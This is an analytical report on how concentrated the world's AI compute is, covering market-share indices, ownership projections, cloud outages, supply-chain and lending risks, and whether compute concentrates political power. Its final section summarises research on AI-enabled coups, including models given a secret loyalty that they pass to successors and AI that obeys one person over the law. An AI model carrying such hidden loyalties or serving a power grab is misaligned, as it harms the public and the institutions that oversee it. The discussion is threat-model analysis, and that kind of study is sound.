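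Chip design is far more concentrated. The figures come from Voronoi's chart of sales in the last quarter of 2025, which includes five designers. The designers it leaves out probably account for less than 10% of compute, and counting them as tiny companies would lower the HHI to about 3,900. But Google and Amazon designed chips almost entirely for their own use at the time. Among the three designers that mainly sold to others, Nvidia had an 89% share and the HHI was about 8,000. This second figure better describes the market for a company that wanted to buy AI chips.

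The country figures are from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, who report that 72% of the world's compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China. The American share is about seven times China's, so the effective number of 1.9 does not mean that there are two evenly matched rivals. Counted by the owner's nationality, the American share at the end of 2025 was even higher, at least 78%, because American companies also have data centres abroad. On that basis, the HHI would be at least 6,100.

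Akimitsu found a similar contrast for AI models. The index for organisations that released frontier models was about 490 in 2025. Chinese organisations released 48% of those models and American ones 41%, so grouping the organisations by country gives an index of about 4,000. An industry with many competing companies can still be concentrated in one or two countries, which matters if the worry is about governments.

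All of these shares would also change with the unit. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit computing capacity. At those rates, chips less than a year old provide 62% of the world's 8-bit capacity but 78% of its capacity for running models as agents. A company that bought most of its chips recently would therefore have a larger share of inference capacity than of H100e. Epoch AI also cautions, in its comparison of Google's chips with other owners', that H100e conversions are most accurate for training.

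### From 63% to 71%

According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. The comparison starts in 2024 because Epoch's TPU data begin only a year earlier, and shares based on a few months of purchases fluctuate too much.

Most of today's compute was sold after that starting point. The quarterly sales in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* add up to about 2.5 million H100e by the end of March 2024 and 20 million by the end of 2025. Over the same period, the hyperscalers' holdings grew from about 1.6 million to 14.2 million, so they bought roughly 12.6 million of the 17.5 million H100e sold, or 72%. That is close to the 71% of the stock they held at the end of 2025, so their share of the stock could rise much further only if they began to buy a larger share of new production.

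An earlier Epoch AI release put the share lower, at "about two-thirds", up from about 60% at the start of 2024. An accounting error probably explains most of the difference. The researchers had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from the "Other" category, so about a million H100e appeared twice. Epoch AI (2026) corrected this on 15 April. With the extra million in the total, the calculation is:

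14.2 million ÷ 21 million = 68%

Removing it gives 71%, with no change in who owns the chips. The correction is nearly half as large as the increase since early 2024. But the increase is similar with or without the correction, so the error doesn't seem to have created the trend.

Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its analysis because the data weren't final. There are signs that the share has fallen since. Nvidia's Hyperscale category made up a smaller part of its data-centre revenue in late 2026 than Epoch AI had estimated for the five hyperscalers in most of 2025, and Anthropic has begun to buy TPUs that Google would once have owned. If the five took 65% of the roughly 22 million H100e sold in the first nine months of 2026, they would have about 28.5 million out of 42 million, or 68%.

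Other reports from 2026 are less helpful than they may seem. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 sites had a combined capacity of 12 million H100e in July, about 27% of the world's deployed compute. These figures imply a world total of 44 million H100e, which is higher than expected from sales up to that date. The 12 million may include planned capacity, since some of the sites were still under construction.

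### Could two developers use most of the world's compute?

Ownership may be levelling off, but OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their share of use. Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead with a deliberately simple projection. The two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

Starting from the end of 2025, their share would double in about two and a half years. The last column of the table shows what this implies for everyone else.

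| End of year | Two developers' share | Growth of everyone else's compute that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 27% | 2.8-fold |
| 2027 | 36% | 2.6-fold |
| 2028 | 47% | 2.4-fold |
| 2029 | 63% | 2.1-fold |
| 2030 | 84% | 1.3-fold |

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share would pass 100% during 2031, so at least one of the growth rates has to change before then. By 2030, the compute of all other users, including Google and Meta, would already be growing by less than a third a year, after more than doubling every year until then. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to outbid those users for nearly all new chips.

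The starting share is reasonable. Epoch AI's later estimates put the two companies at 2.9 million H100e, which is 18% of the total if 16 million H100e are in operation, or 24% if 12 million are. The growth rates make a much bigger difference. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing only threefold a year. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

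Compute can grow faster or slower than spending. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so tripling spending in a year would buy 3.9 times as much compute. But rental prices rose in 2026, so the same money may have bought less.

The world's total also seems to be growing more slowly than the projection assumes. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI's older estimate of 3.3-fold growth included the surge of 2023. If the total grows 2.6-fold a year, the two developers would have 73% of it after three years by quadrupling their compute annually, or 31% by tripling it. The original assumptions give 47%.

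Tripling every year for five years would be hard to sustain in any case. It would turn 16 million H100e into 3.9 billion. Supplying that much compute with B200s would take about 3,200 gigawatts of IT power, more than six times the average output of all American power stations in 2025. Future chips will do more work per watt, but efficiency would have to improve more than sixfold to bring demand down to that output.

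Money could also run short. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, continued quadrupling would require capital spending to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Both can be right, because the projection's first two years require far less money than its last two.

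Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects concentration sooner. He forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of capacity this year, 50 next year and 70 the year after, with the two companies taking half of the additions by the end of 2027. New chips will do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so he expects their half to outperform all existing chips combined.

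This reasoning leaves out the rivals, who get the other half of the additions and also receive efficient new chips. Two companies that never take more than half of the new compute in any year can't end up with more than half of the total, however good the new chips are. Patel's conclusion therefore holds only if the two companies take more than half of the new compute during 2028, or if much of their rivals' compute is unusable.

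We can roughly estimate how much more by assuming that 18 gigawatts were running at the end of 2025, that the two companies have 35% of the compute by the end of 2027, and that chips installed in 2028 do four times as much work per watt as the older stock. The two companies would then need about 55% of the 2028 additions to reach a majority, only slightly more than the half Patel expects them to be taking already. His forecast is also close to Epoch AI's illustration, in which the two companies reach 47% at the end of 2028 and a majority early the next year.

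### Links between companies and shares of markets

Two papers from 2026 apply the same index to the AI supply chain and get seemingly contradictory results. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) built a network of relationships between organisations, such as supplying chips, investing or renting out computing capacity. Starting from 36 model developers, they searched the web month by month from November 2022 and used a language model to extract relationships from the pages. Their data covers more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations.

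For compute and hardware, their index is 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be 540 on the scale used by competition authorities, with an effective number of about 19. Akimitsu instead used companies' market shares at each step of the supply chain:

| Step | Largest suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Top three, 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | Top three, 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top company, about 57% | 4,174 |
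| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |

One of the two papers measures links, which show that two organisations have a relationship, and the other measures market shares, which show how much an organisation sells. Suppose ten cloud companies have ten customers each, but one company has 90% of the chips and the other nine share the rest equally. Each company has a tenth of the links, so an index based on links is 0.10, or 1,000 on the 10,000-point scale, while an index based on chips is about 8,100 on that scale. Both calculations are correct, but converting them to the same scale doesn't make them comparable.

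The links also depend on what companies and journalists publish. Cen and colleagues note that private deals are missing and that coverage is densest for large model developers. Their network is better for tracing who depends on whom, including through intermediaries, than for measuring how much compute anyone has.

Akimitsu's index for cloud services also needs care, because it uses general cloud infrastructure revenue as a stand-in for installed compute. It includes ordinary computing and storage but leaves out chips that companies such as Meta keep for themselves, so it is partly a coincidence that the index is close to the 1,260 for compute ownership. Akimitsu also treats companies not listed individually as tiny, so the results are lower limits. This hardly matters for packaging, where a single company with the remaining 10% would add only 100 points.

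A high index doesn't show how much damage a supplier could do, either. Akimitsu separates the effect of a higher price from the effect of a lost supply. For a small price change:

percentage rise in product cost = input's share of cost × percentage rise in input's price

If a material makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a 10% rise in its price adds only 0.01% to that cost. Gallium, a metal used in some electronics, is such an input, and China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply. Akimitsu concludes that the danger from such an input is losing it altogether, because a manufacturer that can't get it may be unable to make the product.

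## Whether concentration spreads technical and financial failures

The argument that concentrated compute creates systemic risk has four premises:

- Many services depend on a few providers.
- A provider can fail as a whole.
- Its customers can't switch to another provider in time.
- The losses spread.

Figures on chip ownership support only the claim that many services depend on a few providers, and they support it weakly. Meta, for example, owns about 11% of the world's compute but mostly uses its chips for its own products. Testing the rest of the argument requires records of real outages and, for financial failures, information about who owes money to whom.

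### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), began to fail in Northern Virginia, and the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reported that users lost access to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Disney+, Snapchat, Venmo and many other services.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. One program regularly writes a new plan listing the addresses that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, each in a separate location, apply the plans. One copy was running unusually late with an old plan when another applied the newest plan and began deleting outdated ones. The slow copy then overwrote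 the new plan with its old one, because it had checked the plan's age only at the start. When the other copy deleted the old plan, no addresses remained, and engineers had to restore them by hand. Amazon ran several copies for reliability, but the interaction between them caused the failure.

Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but most of the outage came afterwards. The system that manages Amazon's servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to re-register them all at once. There were so many that registrations expired before the system could finish, which created more work. Newly started servers then had to wait for their network settings. Automatic health checks wrongly marked some working machines as broken and took them out of service, which reduced the available capacity.

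A shortage of working chips did not cause any of this, since servers that customers had started before the outage kept running throughout. ChatGPT went down even though OpenAI rented its chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, presumably because some other part of the service relied on Amazon. A table of who rents chips from whom would not have shown that dependence.

Parts of Amazon's cloud also kept working, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them. But a few functions in other regions depended on Northern Virginia. For about an hour and a half, users of Amazon's Redshift data service in every region couldn't run queries with one type of login. Amazon also switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix it, which suggests other regions could have had the same failure.

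### Owner, region, software or power supply

The table compares the October 2025 outage with four from 2026 listed in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). The last column gives each company's estimated share of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

| Outage | What failed | Duration | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, October 2025 | Address software in one region | 14.5 hours | 12.5% |
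| Cloudflare, February 2026 | A clean-up program | 6 hours | Not a large owner |
| Amazon, March 2026 | Buildings in two neighbouring countries | Months | 12.5% |
| Google, October 2026 | Power supply to one London site | About 6 hours | 25% |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Network and server software | Over 24 hours | 17% |

Microsoft's outage came closest to the failure of a whole provider. It began around midday in the United States on 12 November, and within an hour users in 74 countries and territories had reported problems, according to ABC News' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026). Microsoft blamed a fault from an earlier network upgrade that surfaced after a later change. According to Haranas, a bug also overwhelmed the servers when their capacity was already low for an unrelated reason. The outage disrupted governments, banks, airlines, health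 services and courts, including one in Manchester where a judge sent the jury home.

These organisations all used Microsoft's email and office software, which has more than 450 million paid business subscriptions. The AI assistant Copilot also went down, but most of the harm would have occurred even if Microsoft had owned no AI chips.

Google, the largest owner of compute, had a much more local failure. A fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to one of its three London zones, and a misconfigured electrical controller contributed to the outage. Customers such as HSBC, Lloyds Bank and Royal Mail had problems for about six hours. Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic, has hardly any AI chips but caused an outage of similar length. Its clean-up program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything, and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers'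 internet addresses.

Five outages are too few to establish a correlation, but they show that a company doesn't need a large share of the world's chips to cause widespread harm. Reliability also varies between one company's regions. *A Year of AWS Outages* (Schmidt, 2026) cites status-page data for 2025 in which Northern Virginia was nearly three times as bad as Amazon's next-worst region. Amazon owns both regions, so an ownership table can't show that difference.

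A supervisor concerned about outages would learn more by counting the essential services that would stop if a particular region or piece of shared software failed for a day. Company reports contain little of this information. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to search 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in the UK. Mentions of AI suppliers were concentrated among a few large companies, led by Microsoft. In 2025, 41% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4% contained what the researchers classified as substantive disclosure of it. Counting mentions of suppliers also gives the same weight to a company that drafts memos with Copilot and a bank that can't check payments without it.

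Several owners can also depend on the same electricity grid. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, projected the 2030 electricity demand of six large American technology companies' data centres. Fewer than ten regions accounted for nearly two-thirds of it. The researchers compared demand with local supply using an index:

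power stress index = data centres' electricity demand ÷ regional generation capacity

The index is nearly 0.5 in Ireland, above 0.25 in Oregon, and below 0.10 in Texas and Japan. In Virginia it is 0.20 to 0.30, and several very large campuses there are in areas with limited transmission lines. A single regional blackout could shut down many of them, regardless of who owns them.

These projections are uncertain, partly because Chen and colleagues used language models to infer where companies would build. The projections also leave out SpaceX and the neoclouds. Where the index is high, a supervisor should ask how much compute would keep running during a grid failure. A high index isn't a probability of blackout, since regions can import electricity and many data centres have backup generators.

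### Moving out of a damaged region

In early March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that water from the fire-fighting caused further damage. Amazon divides each region into at least three zones, all within 100 kilometres of one another so that data can travel between them quickly. This protects customers against a fire at one site, but a war can damage several zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE, more than standard recovery plans allowed for.

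The cost of preparing for such a loss is easy to calculate. If a region has *n* equal zones and must keep all its work going after losing *k* of them:

highest safe load = (n − k) ÷ n

If a region has three zones, each can be at most 67% full if the region has to survive the loss of one zone, and at most 33% full if it has to survive the loss of two. Few companies would pay to keep two-thirds of their machines idle.

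Recovery was slow. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). At the end of April, Amazon still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). By September, Amazon had told customers that it couldn't restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

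Most customers re-established their operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach, according to an Amazon notice relayed by StatusGator. According to a summary of Ars Technica's *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers*, the Dubai company Careem moved overnight, and Amazon waived $150 million in charges.

Amazon's size helped its customers. It had 39 regions, so they could leave the damaged ones without learning a new provider's systems. A small company with three data centres in the Gulf might have had nowhere to move its customers. Microsoft's customers couldn't avoid the November fault by changing regions, because it affected the same service across much of the world.

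Large providers may also fail less often, but when one does fail, many customers lose service at once. That matters because a hospital whose computers fail can send patients elsewhere only if other hospitals' computers are still working. Suppose one large provider is down 0.2% of the time, and ten small ones are each down 1% of the time, independently of one another. A customer loses about 18 hours a year with the large provider and 88 hours with a small one, so every customer has reason to choose the large one. But then they all lose the same 18 hours, whereas five or more of the small providers would be down together for less than a second a year. In practice that overlap would be longer, because many small providers use the same software and power grids.

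AI work can be harder to move than ordinary cloud services because there may not be enough spare chips. If an owner with a share *s* of the world's compute lost all of it, the other owners could replace it only if they had this much spare capacity:

spare capacity needed = s ÷ (1 − s)

Replacing Google's whole fleet would take a third of the other owners' compute, while replacing Oracle's would take only about 6%. This calculation depends directly on ownership share, but none of the outages came close to removing an owner's whole fleet. Rental prices in 2026 suggest that the other owners had little compute to spare. In an emergency, developers could pause training and use the freed chips to answer users' requests, but programs tuned for one type of chip may need changes before they run well on another.

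Some customers could switch to another AI model instead. Akimitsu estimates an HHI of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, so they have several alternatives. Switching still takes preparation. Neely (2026), in *Your AI supplier's concentration risk is your risk*, notes that many organisations run customer service or software development on one model through one cloud. He considers a single supplier the right choice for unimportant work, because maintaining an alternative costs money and slows teams down. For critical work, he wants boards to know how long a switch would take and whether anyone has tested it. Supervisors could collect the results of such tests from banks, hospitals and utilities.

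The losses from a cloud outage can be large even without a chain reaction. Haranas cites a forecast by the software company New Relic that a serious outage costs a business an average of $1.85 million an hour. Most of this harm comes from many customers losing the same service at once, and it largely stops when the service returns. British police, for example, asked people to phone in urgent reports while their online system was down. Permanent data loss, as in the Gulf, is an exception.

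### One chip designer and one manufacturer

All the large owners buy from Nvidia, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of their chips, whoever designs them. A war or major earthquake in Taiwan could therefore cut off new chips to every hyperscaler at once, even if existing chips were evenly divided among them.

The effects would be slower than those of a cloud outage, because installed chips would keep working. Companies could also continue to expand for a quarter or two with chips they had bought but not yet installed. After that, growth would stop. If the world's compute would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold a year, six months without growth would leave it at 62% of its expected level:

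1 ÷ 2.6^0.5 = 0.62

OpenAI and Anthropic would be especially exposed because their plans depend on rapid expansion. Companies with large fleets would also grow less than expected, but their existing chips would become scarcer and probably more valuable.

Research on other industries supports the claim that supply failures spread. Carvalho and colleagues traced how the 2011 earthquake in Japan affected both the suppliers and the customers of the companies it hit. Barrot and Sauvagnat, cited by Akimitsu, found that natural disasters that hit suppliers caused large losses for their customers, mainly where the input was specialised and hard to replace. AI chips and their packaging are among the most specialised inputs.

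Some of the bottlenecks are easier to remove in the long run. Akimitsu compared mineral reserves with refining and found that most of the concentration arises in refining rather than in reserves. Gallium, for instance, is a by-product of common aluminium ores, so other countries could refine more of it. In a sudden cut-off, new refineries would come too late, and manufacturers would have to rely on their stocks.

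Dependence on Nvidia is a different problem. If Nvidia went bankrupt, its chips would still run and another company could buy its designs. A serious flaw in its chips or software could do more immediate harm, because it might affect many owners at once. The overheating of Nvidia's Blackwell racks was a mild example. Google and Amazon have reduced their dependence on Nvidia by designing their own chips, but they still rely on TSMC to make them.

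For supply failures, the most useful indicators are how many weeks companies' stocks of chips and memory would last, and how much advanced packaging capacity is outside Taiwan. A supervisor could compare how long the stocks would last with how long it takes to get a new production line running.

### From a developer's promise to a lender's loss

Financial trouble can spread even if every data centre keeps running. A developer promises to rent compute for several years, and the cloud company adds the contract to its backlog, which is the revenue that customers have promised but not yet paid. The cloud company then buys chips, often with borrowed money. If the developer can't pay, the cloud company loses revenue but still has to repay its debt, and it will probably order fewer chips from Nvidia.

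OpenAI is the clearest example of a developer with very large commitments. The investor Steve Eisman, quoted by Neely, says that OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's backlog of roughly $600 billion. Neely stresses that this is Eisman's claim and that Eisman has investments at stake. If the claim is right and OpenAI eventually paid only 60% of what it promised, Oracle would lose $120 billion of expected revenue, a fifth of its backlog. Oracle could limit the damage by cancelling purchases it hadn't yet made, but it would still have to repay any debt it took on for the rest. Oracle's 5% share of the world's compute does not reflect this exposure.

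Nvidia's filings show that it depends on a few direct customers. According to Neely, five of them owed about 70% of the money Nvidia was due from customers (22%, 14%, 13%, 11% and 10%). Its three largest direct customers brought in 44% of revenue in the first half of the financial year. These figures indicate which customers might fail to pay Nvidia for chips it has already delivered, but they are less useful for predicting whose future orders might disappear, because many direct customers are server makers.

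Adding up commitments, backlogs, chip orders and loans would overstate the risk. A developer's promise to pay $10 billion can also appear as $10 billion in a cloud company's backlog, support $7 billion of chip orders and serve as security for a $6 billion loan. These amounts add up to $33 billion, but they all depend on the developer paying the original $10 billion.

A contract's terms can matter more than its size. Suppose a neocloud owes lenders $3 billion over three years and has a $5 billion contract for the same period, with equal payments each year. The contract would cover the debt if it ran its full term, but if the customer can leave on 90 days' notice, the neocloud can count on only about $400 million. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX have such a clause, so most of their headline value isn't a firm commitment.

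Lenders also depend on rental prices. At Colossus 1, each B200 and its share of the site cost about $80,000. If customers pay $3 an hour and rent it 80% of the time, it earns $21,000 a year and takes almost four years to earn back its cost, even before paying for electricity and staff. At the October 2026 short-notice price of $6.01, it would take less than two years, and at $1.50, more than seven. A fall in rental prices would weaken every lender whose loans were secured on similar chips. If some of them seized and sold their chips, resale prices could fall further, which would spread losses to companies that had no contract with the original borrower.

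Cloud companies are also linked to AI developers through investments. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*). A cloud company could therefore lose both a customer and the value of its stake if a developer failed. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* warns that losses could reach ordinary savers through index funds in their pension accounts. A fall in share prices would be enough to cause these losses, even if no bank or cloud company went bankrupt.

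The wider economy is also exposed to a drop in spending. Carpinelli and colleagues, Bank of Italy economists writing in their own names, found that information technology contributed 7.6, 4.5 and 1.3 percentage points to American investment growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Total investment grew by 7.1%, 4.4% and 1%, so without that contribution it would have fallen slightly in each quarter. The category includes software and computers unrelated to AI. Much of the hardware is also imported, so a fall in chip purchases would reduce American GDP by less than the drop in investment, and more of the damage would fall on manufacturers abroad.

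Carpinelli and colleagues argue that at current prices and levels of use, revenue from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as building them has. They don't predict a crash, but they see a medium-term risk because future demand is uncertain and companies have to replace the equipment after only a few years.

Hyperscalers are probably best able to survive such a fall. Carpinelli and colleagues think that conventional services still bring in most of the hyperscalers' cloud revenue, and Google, Amazon and Meta also have large businesses outside the cloud. Neoclouds that borrow against a few contracts have fewer other sources of revenue. CoreWeave is an example, with two dominant customers, though it owned only about 4% of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

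A supervisor should compare each company's debt payments with the revenue its customers can't cancel, and check how much of that revenue comes from its largest customer. Banks and investment funds could report the total they have lent against AI chips or rental contracts. Combining these figures would show whether many lenders depend on the same developer, which a supervisor can't learn from an ownership table or any one lender's accounts.

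### Who would own the chips after a crash?

A crash wouldn't necessarily reduce concentration. Wheeler (2026) compares AI with the railway industry in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* and warns that dominant companies could absorb failing rivals unless regulators act first. Consultants quoted in Fierce Network's *Frenzied investment in AI is headed toward mass consolidation* expect many start-ups to end up inside bigger platforms. The article suggests that neoclouds would follow and that mergers among the largest companies are perhaps several years away.

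In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) compares a possible crash with the collapse of the late-1990s fibre-optic boom and argues that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy assets cheaply. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* gives less reason to expect the benefits to spread widely, since it finds that the conditions that allowed this after earlier booms are missing. But it suggests that openly available AI models could remain useful to others after a crash.

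These outcomes could occur together, because a data centre contains assets with very different lifespans. Buildings and grid connections last for decades and would suit an infrastructure fund. Chips lose value much faster and earn nothing without customers and skilled staff, so they would better suit a cloud company. If Microsoft bought CoreWeave, for example, the HHI for compute ownership would rise by only about 150 points, to roughly 1,400, still well below the merger threshold. But companies looking for chips to rent would lose the largest neocloud as an independent supplier.

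## Whether concentrated compute concentrates power

Companies that rent chips would probably pay more if there were fewer independent suppliers. Some researchers worry about a much worse result of concentration, in which a small group uses its compute to take over a government. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes how this could happen.

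### From chips to a coup

Large projects have always needed many people's cooperation. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. The need for cooperation also limits coups, because soldiers can refuse orders and officials can resign or talk to the press. A group whose AI systems did the work would need to win over far fewer people.

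The argument that concentrated compute concentrates power has several steps. A company with more chips can train more capable AI or run more copies of it. That AI helps build the next generation, so the company's lead over its rivals grows. A few executives or officials can direct the AI without anyone else's consent. Finally, the courts, voters, rival companies and armed forces that would normally restrain them notice too late or are too weak to act.

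Each of the four steps could fail. If each has a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 6% chance, which is still alarming for an outcome this bad. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), concentration alone is not enough, because the argument also needs an explanation of how influence becomes harmful and why the usual corrections fail. The argument doesn't require AI to malfunction. A LessWrong post also titled *Extreme power concentration* makes it while assuming that AI reliably does what its operators want.

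Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar focus mostly on how a few people could direct AI. A head of state could commission military AI that obeys one person instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which the models might pass on when they help to train their successors. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI with abilities, such as military planning or hacking, that nobody else can match.

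Exclusive access to an AI system depends most on compute, because it is easier to keep when rivals lack the chips to build a similar one. Planting a secret loyalty requires access to a training run, which an employee could have even at a company with a modest share of the world's chips, and a president could command military AI without owning a data centre.

*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a 2026 forum post, argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has brought closer the danger of a group hacking enough military AI systems to tip a constitutional crisis in its favour, because the model finds and exploits software flaws by itself. But this would work only after armed forces had widely deployed fully autonomous systems.

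In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar also argued that gradual shifts in power may be as dangerous as deliberate coups. For example, governments now have a financial reason to keep their citizens healthy and productive, since workers pay taxes. 80,000 Hours warns that this reason would disappear if AI companies provided most of the revenue. This could happen without a plot if a few companies earned most of the income, so concentrated compute may matter more for gradual shifts than for coups.

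### Does more compute mean better AI?

The number of copies that a company can run is directly proportional to its compute:

copies = chips × useful operations per chip per second ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second)

Suppose a model needs 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token (a word or part of a word), each copy produces 50 tokens a second, and an H100 reaches a tenth of its peak speed, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. One H100 can then run ten copies, and a million can run ten million. These inputs are illustrative, but doubling the chips would double the workforce whatever their values.

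The link between compute and model quality is looser. The table gives estimates for the end of 2025. Its last column shows which three developers together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, a 2025 figure cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026).

| Developer | H100e owned by its company (millions) | H100e used by the developer (millions) | Top three in business use |
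|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Very few | 1.74 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 5.0 | 1.58 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Very few | 1.19 | Yes |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.25 | 1.00 | No |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | 0.62 | No |

Chip ownership is a poor guide to commercial success among the five developers. Google, Meta and SpaceX owned the most chips, but only Google was among the three leaders in business use. Compute used is a better guide, since the three developers that used the most were also the three leaders. This is weak evidence, because with only five developers the two groups would match by chance one time in ten. The estimated ranges of compute used by Anthropic and Meta also overlap, so the top three by that measure is uncertain.

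Successful companies can also buy more compute, so some of the causation runs from success to compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company signed large contracts for chips soon afterwards. Companies with popular models also need chips to serve their users. OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute to serve users and the rest for research and training, so about 0.9 million H100e went to improving its models.

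Meta owned almost 30% more compute than OpenAI rented, yet it was still trying to catch up in May 2026. It had used many of its chips to recommend posts and adverts, and made frontier AI a priority only in late 2025. But a large owner can change its priorities quickly. If Google had given DeepMind its whole operational fleet at the end of 2025, DeepMind would have had about twice as much compute as OpenAI. Google would have had to abandon its cloud customers and stop using AI in search and advertising to do this.

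Google's troubles in 2026 show that success in AI depends on much besides compute. *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖, 2026), a Chinese report on turmoil at the company, says that Google had twice postponed Gemini 4 by August. It had released only smaller models, which failed to match Anthropic's or OpenAI's and, in 肖's view, even trailed the best Chinese models. 肖 blames long-standing conflicts, including DeepMind's competition with Google Cloud for resources. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had moved to another role, and the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had left with several leading researchers to start a company.

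That month SemiAnalysis said that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. By the end of November, DeepTech深科技 was asking why Gemini was suddenly good again (*Gemini为什么突然又行了？*, 2026). Google's share of the world's compute can't have changed much in three months, so it explains neither the slump nor the recovery.

Chinese developers have also done well with few chips. China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, but its best models are only months behind. The performance gap between the two countries' top models was about 2.7% in 2026, according to a report summarised by Fudan University. That figure probably understates the gap, because scores on a leading coding test had reached nearly 100%, according to the same summary, which leaves little room for one model to beat another.

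*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. It predicted that a shortage of good chips would make frontier models much more expensive for Chinese developers to build, but not impossible. China's chips are also divided among dozens of developers, so each leading developer probably has far less compute than OpenAI. Staying close behind may take less compute than leading, because a follower can learn from published methods and from the leaders' models.

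A frontier developer therefore needs a lot of compute, but beyond that point its share is a weak predictor of how good its models will be and a better one of how many copies it can run.

### Can a lead feed on itself?

A small lead could still become decisive if AI takes over much of the work of building AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems are increasingly used in research at leading companies, which some observers see as a sign that full automation is coming. In November 2026 DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

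Full automation still seems some way off, though. In October the forecasting company FutureSearch judged that DeepMind was significantly short of its own thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research, citing the Gemini 4 Argon model's documentation, which lists both as not reached. This doesn't contradict Kavukcuoglu, because AI can do a lot of useful work without reaching either threshold, but the head of a laboratory also has reasons to make a comeback sound exciting.

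When AI speeds up research, the leading developer can get further ahead in capability while staying the same number of months ahead. Suppose it is six months ahead of its rival when its AI becomes good enough to triple the speed of research. Over the next six months, it makes progress that would have taken 18 months at the old pace. The rival's AI then reaches the same point, and its research speeds up too. The leader's AI is now much further ahead, but the rival will still reach the leader's current level in six months.

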